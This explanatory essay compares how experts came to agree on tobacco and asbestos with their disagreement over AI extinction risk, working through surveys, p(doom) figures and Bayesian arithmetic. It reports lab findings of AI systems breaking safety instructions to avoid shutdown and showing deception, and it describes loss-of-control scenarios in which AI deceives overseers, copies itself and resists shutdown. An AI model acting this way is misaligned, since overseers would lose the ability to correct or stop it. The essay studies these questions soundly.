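# Expert agreement on tobacco and asbestos compared with expert disagreement on AI risk

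## What is being compared

Cigarette smoking causes lung cancer, and breathing asbestos fibres causes several diseases of the lungs and the lining around them. Almost nobody who has studied these questions now doubts either claim. Scientists came to agree about cigarettes between 1950 and 1964, when the US Surgeon General published a committee's report on smoking. They took longer to agree about asbestos, and did so one disease at a time.

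Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) have reached no such agreement about whether AI could destroy humanity. Some think it could well kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans, while others put the chance near zero. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of such an outcome. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5%.

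This report examines what an outsider can conclude from this division, given how experts came to agree about tobacco and asbestos. Most people cannot judge the technical arguments about AI, just as most smokers in 1955 could not judge a statistical study of lung cancer, so they look to see whether the experts agree. Doctors once disagreed about cigarettes too, while cigarettes were killing people. The comparison with AI works only if "agreement" means the same thing in each case and the experts were answering the same sort of question.

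### Three things called consensus

From here on, "consensus" means agreement among most, but not necessarily all, of the people who have studied a question. People offer at least three quite different things as proof of consensus.

One kind of agreement is a majority in a poll of practitioners. The result depends on who replies and how the question is worded. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, tried to deal with wording by asking about extinction or a similar outcome in four versions. Its *FAQ* on methods gives a median answer of 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. A poll can also find a majority on one question while respondents remain far apart on another. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced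 systems, but those researchers could still hold very different views of the danger.

A petition is weaker evidence of agreement than a poll, because nobody knows how many people declined to sign. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI progress outruns anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The number of signatures does not show what share of employees agree.

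Official review bodies produce another kind of agreement. A government or international organisation appoints a panel, which reviews the literature and settles on a text that all its members can sign. Measuring this kind of consensus means reading the text and the rules under which members approved it. The best-known example is the 1964 report on smoking. The closest equivalent for AI is a 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, with a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus. The members describe the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) as a "broad consensus" that no member need endorse in full. They agreed that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", wording that a member could accept whether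 they put the probability of such outcomes at 1% or 60%.

A panel can even reach agreement that expert opinion on a question is divided. More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a separate assessment with advisers from over 30 countries. They cautioned that expert views vary widely on the chance of people losing control of AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

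The remaining candidate is the absence of live dispute in the research literature. As scientists come to agree on a claim, they stop arguing about it and start building on it. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, developed a way to measure this without asking experts for their opinions. They treated the papers on a topic as points in a network and the citations between them as lines. In a divided field the papers cluster into camps, and as consensus forms, those divisions matter less to the network's structure. They tested the method on claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not.

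Counting citations has weaknesses. Scientists cite both papers they admire and papers they think are wrong, and three critics objected that the procedure ignores the difference. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* is Shwed and Bearman's reply. A literature can also show little disagreement for bad reasons. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence for an operation on bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, found that surgeons who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned it drew only two citations in the network the reviewers mapped. Such agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement people have reached separately. In another example, Kauk put the extinction question to 241 AI language models, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave. He thinks the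 models were probably repeating published expert polls, among other things, so their agreement adds little.

On smoking, these measures gave different results. In June 1957 the Surgeon General declared that the official position of the US Public Health Service was that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer. A year later only 44% of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer, according to a Gallup survey cited in the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Gallup polled the public, and doctors might have answered differently. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes citation data that showed high levels of dispute over smoking in the 1970s, years after the 1964 report. Interviews linked the dispute to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette. These scientists are unlikely to have thought ordinary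 cigarettes were harmless, so the citation data may reflect a disagreement about what to do next.

People usually have official reports in mind when they say that experts agree about smoking, but polls when they say that experts are divided about AI, so the comparison is between two different kinds of evidence.

### Finding a cause and forecasting an event

Researchers who study whether smoking causes lung cancer are trying to explain deaths that have already occurred, and they have patients and death certificates to examine. Their answer is a causal finding. An estimate of the chance that AI causes catastrophe this century is a forecast, because the catastrophe has not occurred and may never occur.

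Causal findings about disease mostly come from two kinds of study. In one, the case-control study, researchers start with people who have the disease and compare their past with that of people who don't. In an invented example, 90 of 100 lung cancer patients had smoked, compared with 60 of 100 patients with broken legs in the same hospital. The odds of having smoked are then six times as high among the cancer patients (9 to 1) as among the others (1.5 to 1). Such a study is quick because the disease has already happened, but it often depends on what patients remember.

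In a cohort study, researchers record the exposure first and then follow people to see who falls ill. Suppose they follow 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers for ten years, and 100 smokers and 10 non-smokers develop lung cancer. The relative risk is the disease rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Here that is 1% divided by 0.1%, or 10. Researchers can't calculate relative risk directly from a case-control study, because they chose how many sick people to include, but for a rare disease the odds ratio is close to it. Ten is about right for real smokers. The 1964 committee estimated that average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times.

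Confounders and latency can both mislead researchers. A confounder is a third factor, linked to both exposure and disease, that could produce an association between them without causation. For example, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because they are more likely to smoke. Latency is the time between exposure and the appearance of disease. If a man starts work with asbestos at 20 and falls ill at 50, the latency is 30 years, and researchers who followed him for only the first ten would have recorded him as healthy.

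With tools like these, researchers can test their disagreements. A sceptic can name a suspected confounder, and someone else can run a study that allows for it. Nobody can run a cohort study of AI catastrophe, because there is no group of civilisations with advanced AI to follow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts. Their median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply on how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The study points to missing base rates, meaning records of how often an event has happened before. Such records exist for cybercrime but not for an AI system permanently escaping human control, so experts cannot check their estimates of that risk against a past frequency. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence on future risks consists of modelling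 exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

Causal questions and forecasts overlap somewhat. An estimate of how many smokers will die next year is also a forecast, but a fairly safe one, because last year's figures are a good guide. Some questions about AI are causal, and researchers can study them now. The United Nations panel records that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Experimenters can change the set-up to find out why. It is hard to get from such results to a numerical estimate of AI risk for the century.

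### What the AI forecasts are forecasts of

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe mostly follow two routes, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm on purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one determined person might do what used to take a team of experts, such as designing a new pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The argument is that developers train these systems instead of writing their goals in line by line, so a system may end up pursuing something its makers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off. A system more capable than people might therefore deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown, and people might be unable to stop it. Axios'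 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds a faster version, in which AI improves AI more quickly than humans can follow. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

Forecasters distinguish two levels of catastrophe. In the surveys discussed later, a global catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a loss from which humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

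P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Someone who thinks the chance is one in twenty has a p(doom) of 5%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent ones: Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic gave more than 10% within a decade, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, gave about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These details are easily lost when estimates are repeated. Shendruk, writing in September 2026, quotes Hubinger's "within the next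 decade" and a few lines later gives it as "by 2030".

Williams's figure is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens first. "If it rains, there is a 60% chance the match is off" is another example. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two people accept both figures, and assume for simplicity that progress will be either slow or rapid. One thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, which gives an overall risk of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. The other thinks it has a 90% chance, which gives 9.2%. Their estimates of the overall risk differ only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

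### Disagreeing over a yes and disagreeing over a number

If seven of ten experts say a factory dust causes lung disease and three say it doesn't, one group is wrong, and a good enough study can show which.

Another hypothetical panel of ten experts estimates the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Their answers are 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, with a median of 5% and a mean of a little over 18%. These answers vary far more than the dust panel's. But nine of the ten would say no if asked whether a catastrophe is more likely than not, and nine would say yes if asked whether the chance is at least 1%. Either result could be reported as expert consensus, the first reassuring and the second alarming, even though the experts' estimates are the same in both cases.

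A vote can also make experts seem to disagree more than they do. If the seven experts who voted that the dust causes disease each thought this was 55% likely, and the three who voted no each thought it was 45% likely, then the panel was close to agreement.

Once it is settled whether asbestos dust causes disease, one side turns out to have been right. If the century passes without an AI catastrophe, a forecast of 90% will look badly wrong, but the outcome will do little to show whether 5% or 20% was the better estimate, since both experts expected the world to survive. An expert who thinks the dust is harmless also sees no need for the factory to control it, whereas an expert who puts extinction at 5% thinks it probably won't happen but may still be very worried.

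People respond to expert disagreement about AI risk in three ways. Some think it resembles the early years of past hazards, when experts still disagreed about dangers that turned out to be real. Others think AI experts disagree because the evidence for catastrophe is weaker than the evidence that led scientists to agree about tobacco and asbestos. A third group thinks expert agreement is the wrong test for deciding what to do about this kind of risk.

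## The view that AI is in the contested early phase of a hazard

People who hold this view point out that qualified people disputed many warnings that later turned out to be right. They add that AI is a young field without settled theory, and that experts in such a field disagree about a great deal. They conclude that expert disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is no reason to think one unlikely.

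Leaded petrol is one of the historical cases. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe a one-day "trial" of the product in the US in 1925, where many experts warned that it would probably damage health. People had known since Roman times that lead harms the nervous system. Companies still sold leaded petrol around the world, governments began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and the treaty that started Europe's phase-out dates from 1998. In the more familiar case of smoking, some respected statisticians and doctors rejected the early studies.

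Experts have also misjudged what their own fields were about to do. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Both stories show that sincere, well-informed sceptics can be wrong, although Yudkowsky (2017) uses them in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to argue about when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous.

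### A young field without settled theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argue that experts disagree about its risks because the field is in an "early, alchemy-like state". Their argument appears in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn publicly about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that experts in a mature technical field don't normally disagree this much about how a machine will behave. By contrast, they think roughly 100 out of 100 scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have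 said that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that immaturity usually makes a technology safer, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, because nobody can build one without understanding in detail how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is an exception, because developers grow these systems through training and can make them more capable each year without understanding what happens inside them. They ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow larger and larger nuclear bombs in the same way. If two thirds of the most decorated physicists warned that the devices might give cancer to large numbers of distant civilians, and the other third called this ridiculous, few people would find the split comforting.

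The thought experiment is persuasive partly because the devices are nuclear bombs, which everyone knows kill people. The imaginary physicists disagree only about how far the harm extends, whereas many AI sceptics doubt that developers are growing anything like a bomb. And if nobody in the field understands these systems well, the worried experts may be mistaken too.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the disagreement among experts fits their picture of AI better than it fits a picture of a mature field with strong foundations, but that it "doesn't establish the book's thesis". They advise readers to study the arguments on both sides and treat the explanation of the disagreement as an afterthought.

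In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that no field of expertise existed for predicting when AI would become powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. An answer draws on computing, neuroscience, economic growth, probability and the history of past hype, and no job or credential covers all of these. People who build AI have some of the relevant knowledge, but he compared relying on them alone to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also doubted that the question suited a university department, because it looked to him more like predicting who will win an election than studying how governments and voters interact.

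Karnofsky's point also applies to estimates of the odds of catastrophe, because most of the AI researchers who answer a survey may not have studied the question. The point was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because the United Nations panel and the *International AI Safety Report* have since given experts the job of reviewing these risks.

He conceded to sceptics that the people discussing the question were few, similar to one another and insular. He had some sympathy for readers who wanted to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts had criticised one another and agreed, as climate scientists have. He answered that the technology might arrive before such a body of experts existed. He added that people who ignore every idea without a robust consensus will never be among the first to act on a true one. That is correct, but the same rule also keeps them from acting early on false ideas.

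### How rarely anyone compares AI with tobacco in this way

Few people who make this argument compare divided AI researchers with the divided doctors of the 1950s, and asbestos barely comes up. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer comparisons with nuclear weapons, and Karnofsky prefers climate change and Covid-19. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper about the large AI conference, explicitly compares AI with another field that was once divided, climate science. It describes "immense disagreement" among AI experts, but argues that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before they built a consensus through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This comparison supports the hope that AI experts can agree, but it doesn't suggest which side they will agree with.

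Writers on AI who mention tobacco usually focus on the companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses cigarette makers as an example of firms that kept their own research from the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier work that draws on tobacco history to explain why AI firms fund academic research. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* contrasts cigarette executives, who called for more research, with AI executives, who in its account talk about existential risk.

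Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) come closest to this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress complained that a California AI bill put misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks. They remove the identifying words from both passages and invite readers to guess who was talking about what. The passages sound alike, but people could justifiably use the same words to ask for more evidence about an imaginary hazard.

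### What early dispute is worth as evidence

Even if experts disputed most confirmed hazards early on, that wouldn't mean most disputed hazards are real. Similarly, very few children who play football become professionals, even though most professionals played as children.

Experts have also disagreed about false alarms. AI Impacts, in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, describes the fear among Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By Arthur Compton's account, a three-in-a-million chance of this was acceptable. Hans Bethe gave a different account of how likely it was. The atmosphere did not ignite when the bomb went off. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) points out how many technological apocalypses people have widely expected. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some warnings are fake. In *Aren't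 people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, also on their site, they cite the hole in the ozone layer as a case where the warning was real, and say that the only way to tell is to look at the details of each case.

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an observer should learn from seeing a dispute. The rule multiplies the odds that a hazard is real by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of early dispute if the hazard is real ÷ chance of early dispute if it is a false alarm)

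Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 100 serious warnings about new technologies, 20 are right and 80 are false alarms. Suppose also that experts dispute 90% of the real hazards in the early years, and 80% of the false alarms. Experts would then dispute 18 real hazards and 64 false alarms, or 82 warnings in all. Someone who knows only that experts dispute a warning should put the chance that it is real at 18 in 82, or 22%, compared with 20% before hearing of the dispute.

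Expert disagreement about AI risk is weak evidence about whether the risk is real, because experts dispute false alarms nearly as often as real hazards. Lead and tobacco were real hazards, so they help estimate only how often experts dispute real ones. Estimating the rate for false alarms would require collecting past cases, including those forgotten because nothing happened, and counting how many of them experts disputed at the time.

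Calling the phase "early" also assumes that the hazard will turn out to be real. The 1950s count as the early phase of the argument about smoking because we now know how it ended. An argument over a false alarm has early years too, and people living through them can't tell whether the hazard is real.

### The reply that the argument is only defensive

People who hold this view can answer that they are rebutting the claim that things will probably be fine because experts disagree, and that they never offered the disagreement as evidence of danger. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) attacks a similar inference, from "we can't predict anything about this" to "it'll be fine". He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology like AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Alexander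 imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. It would be strange to relax because nobody had any idea what it was going to do.

The arithmetic gives more support to this modest version of the argument. If experts dispute 90% of real hazards early on, a dispute cannot be strong evidence of safety, however common disputes are among false alarms. Even if experts disputed all 80 false alarms in the example, the chance that a disputed hazard is real would be 18 in 98, or about 18%, only slightly below the original 20%.

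This result depends heavily on the 90% figure. If experts dispute only half of the real hazards and 90% of the false alarms, the chance falls to 10 in 82, or about 12%, and division among experts is somewhat reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think scientists would have agreed almost unanimously about the danger of thermonuclear war, which would make it a real hazard that experts did not dispute. A few famous cases are therefore not enough even for the defensive argument, which requires early dispute to be normal for real hazards, or at least for those in immature fields. The second claim is plausible, but nobody in this debate has counted how often experts disputed such hazards early on.

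When the defence succeeds, people keep whatever estimate they had before they heard about the disagreement, and they still need a reason for it. Alexander shows how little history helps. One person can argue that the risk is about 0%, because none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity. Another can argue that it is about 100%, because a more intelligent species has replaced and wiped out its predecessor about a dozen times in human ancestry. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, but says he reached that figure by thinking about the question at length.

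Bengio also does not treat disagreement among researchers as proof that either side is right. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asks how rational colleagues with similar values can disagree so strongly, and answers partly with cognitive biases, including his own. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in remarks published by openparliament.ca, that because researchers disagree about what will happen, governments should pay for better understanding and make sure to avoid the catastrophic outcomes.

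### What its holders should expect to see

The defensive argument implies nothing about how the disagreement will end. But people who think AI really is where smoking was in the early 1950s should expect estimates of the risk to converge upwards as evidence comes in, because sceptics will raise theirs. They can't consistently expect new evidence to raise their own estimates on average, since they would already have made any increase they foresaw. They should also expect the people who study the question most to be more worried than those who study it least.

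Some of the evidence has developed as proponents of this view expected. At the launch of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year" and that AI models were now showing early signs of deception and cheating (*Yoshua Bengio*). Individual researchers have also become more worried. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. The quotation comes from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on Yudkowsky and Soares's site. Everyone quoted there had signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, so the collection is a poor place to look for sceptics changing their minds. Quotations are also unreliable for tracking trends. The same collection has Hinton putting the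 risk at more than 50% in 2024, while Axios, in September 2026, gave his estimate as 10% to 20%.

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that in the last years or months before human-level AI arrived, experts would still be arguing about whether it was close, because every sign of it would be open to another interpretation. If the same is true of the danger, experts may agree too late. Lung cancer killed smokers one at a time, so researchers could count the deaths and persuade doubters while most smokers were still alive. Lasting disagreement would also make it harder to test the view that AI is in the early phase of a hazard, because such disagreement would be compatible with either a real danger or a false alarm.

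In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher with ten years in the field writes that colleagues often do not know the arguments for existential risk. The researcher says that after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most people in the field had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety are the least concerned, though this may be because people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

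## The view that the division reflects weaker evidence

People who hold this view think the comparison with smoking fails because smoking researchers could count cases. By the early 1950s they had compared the habits of lung cancer patients with those of other patients, and a doctor who rejected the link still had to explain why the two groups differed. Someone who rejects a 20% estimate of AI catastrophe has no such result to explain, because the estimate came from argument and judgement, which might lead someone else to 0.1%. On this view, researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100% because there was so little evidence to narrow them.

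Some people who take the danger seriously accept much of this. Grey and Segerie, whose review describes many routes to catastrophe, concede that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom) and that each figure reflects one person's assessment of factors such as how hard AI will be to control.

### Where a probability could come from

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, a reliable model or their own judgement, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

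Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have had one. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. In politics the choice is harder. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared its situation with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either, because, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the resulting estimate of the chance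 of extinction would probably be tiny but would cover only current technology.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no equivalent model for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far shakier than the asteroid physics. Even if that assumption is right, it wouldn't show whether people would lose control of AI.

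The remaining basis for estimating the risk is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on short-range questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the forecasters' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how things would go wrong.

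Choosing whom to trust by track record may not work for tiny risks, because someone who greatly exaggerates them can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. To be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster come out ahead, it would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

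This is a good reason to distrust a forecaster's track record as support for an estimate of 1%. It is a much weaker reason to distrust the record as support for an estimate of 50%, because a forecaster who often gave 50% to unlikely events would soon have a visibly poor record. Against the higher estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other argument, that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI.

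Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people already worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. They admit that there are also reasons for underestimating the risk, but find those less persuasive. They leave those reasons aside because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to justify their numbers.

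Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who do, because they think a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism. That rule seems too strict, since it would stop anyone from estimating the risk of a new kind of accident before the first one happened. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, partly because they let others check who repeatedly predicts AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful. The remaining dispute is over whether someone who forecasts milestones well knows anything special about extinction.

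Their conclusion that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk is harder to defend. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if the uncertainty is as deep as they say. They had promised to argue the point in a later essay, but their case against the probabilities doesn't support it. They have a stronger case for policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, an approach they developed further in 2026 with Rishi Bommasani.

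### Arguments that the risk is low

A lack of evidence can't show that the risk is close to zero, so people who think it is need other arguments. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely". They say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. They argue that a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and data centres.

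That would change if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chip factories, or if governments gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues describe such steps as "checkpoints", where people would see the danger growing and could intervene. Until then, they would rather governments dealt with harms that researchers have already documented, such as surveillance and biased decisions. They compare giving priority to extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm outweighs everything else if its probability is above zero. They still support some research on extinction risks.

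The comparison with Pascal works against someone who relies on a tiny probability of an infinite loss, but not against the median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey. A 5% chance of losing eight billion lives is alarming even though the loss is finite, so Richards and colleagues have to rely on the checkpoints to show that the probability is low.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the checkpoints argument premise by premise and find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence would by definition plan and persuade much better than people. It might make money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it and acquire resources without permission. The most dependable checkpoint is the decision whether to build such a system at all, which people would have to make before seeing what the system does.

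The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman wrote *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* in October 2026, the month after OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He accepts that AI will increasingly outperform people at tasks that used to count as signs of intelligence, but he doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Existing systems can rewrite parts of their own code or improve algorithms used to train them, but people still set the goals and the tests. Klainerman compares this with attempts to create life from simple chemicals, where after seventy years biologists can produce many of the components but can't make them work together as a living cell. He thinks people who predict an explosion should have to explain how a process that optimises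 for a given target could keep inventing new concepts.

Klainerman asks for a mechanism, which is reasonable to ask of anyone nearly certain of doom. But his comparison with biology doesn't show that the mechanism is impossible, and several routes to catastrophe don't need it. For example, a person could use AI to design a pathogen without an intelligence explosion. Klainerman himself lists misuse and failures of control among the dangers that deserve immediate attention.

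### Remembered warnings and forgotten ones

People who doubt the warnings about AI can also object that tobacco and asbestos are unrepresentative examples, remembered because the warnings about them were right. Anyone who reasons from such cases will trust new warnings too much.

The European Environment Agency faced a similar complaint about its reports on ignored early warnings. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second report, Hansen and Tickner (2013) looked for the missing cases by collecting 88 examples that other writers had called false alarms or over-regulation. They checked each against later scientific reviews. The number of cases in each of their categories is as follows.

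| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 |
| Genuine false positive | 4 |

The 28 real risks include asbestos in schools and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, both of which critics had dismissed as scares. Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulators rarely act against dangers that don't exist.

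Their count is less helpful on whether warnings tend to be right, because it leaves out some false alarms. A case qualified as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk was absent. The count therefore excludes the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. It also excludes the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer.

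The share of warnings that were right depends heavily on how these cases are counted. If only the 28 real risks and the four false positives count, the share is 88%. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 uncertain cases were also false, it falls to 37%. The true share is surely below 88% and probably above 37%.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the analysis for labelling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, and in some cases for treating an ambiguous statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The sample is also odd because it consists of warnings that critics of regulation chose to attack, and it still omits warnings that everyone has forgotten.

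A smaller collection avoids part of this problem. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed in a 1977 book, when many of the answers were still unclear. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid, according to the magazine Resources, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agency or a campaign group. This is difficult to apply to AI because many of the people giving warnings are distinguished scientists, but their estimates of extinction risk aren't research results.

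These figures weaken the selection objection, because warnings that became public controversies were right fairly often. But they don't provide a starting probability for AI, because most of the cases concerned chemicals, drugs and food, where researchers could look for people or animals that had already been harmed.

Two of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives were forecasts of events, one about a maize disease and the other about swine flu. In 1976 twelve American soldiers caught a new strain of swine flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and its appearance fitted several theories about when the next epidemic was due. Experts who met President Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. Two cases prove little,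 but the flu experts agreed with one another, and the epidemic they forecast never came.

### Why missing deaths are weak reassurance

The main reply to this view is that weak evidence of danger isn't evidence of safety. Hansen and Tickner found that critics often confused the two in the 32 uncertain cases. With mobile phones, for example, most studies had followed users for less than ten years, too short a time to rule out a disease that develops slowly. The problem is worse for human extinction, because nobody would be left to study it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept at the start of their essay that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

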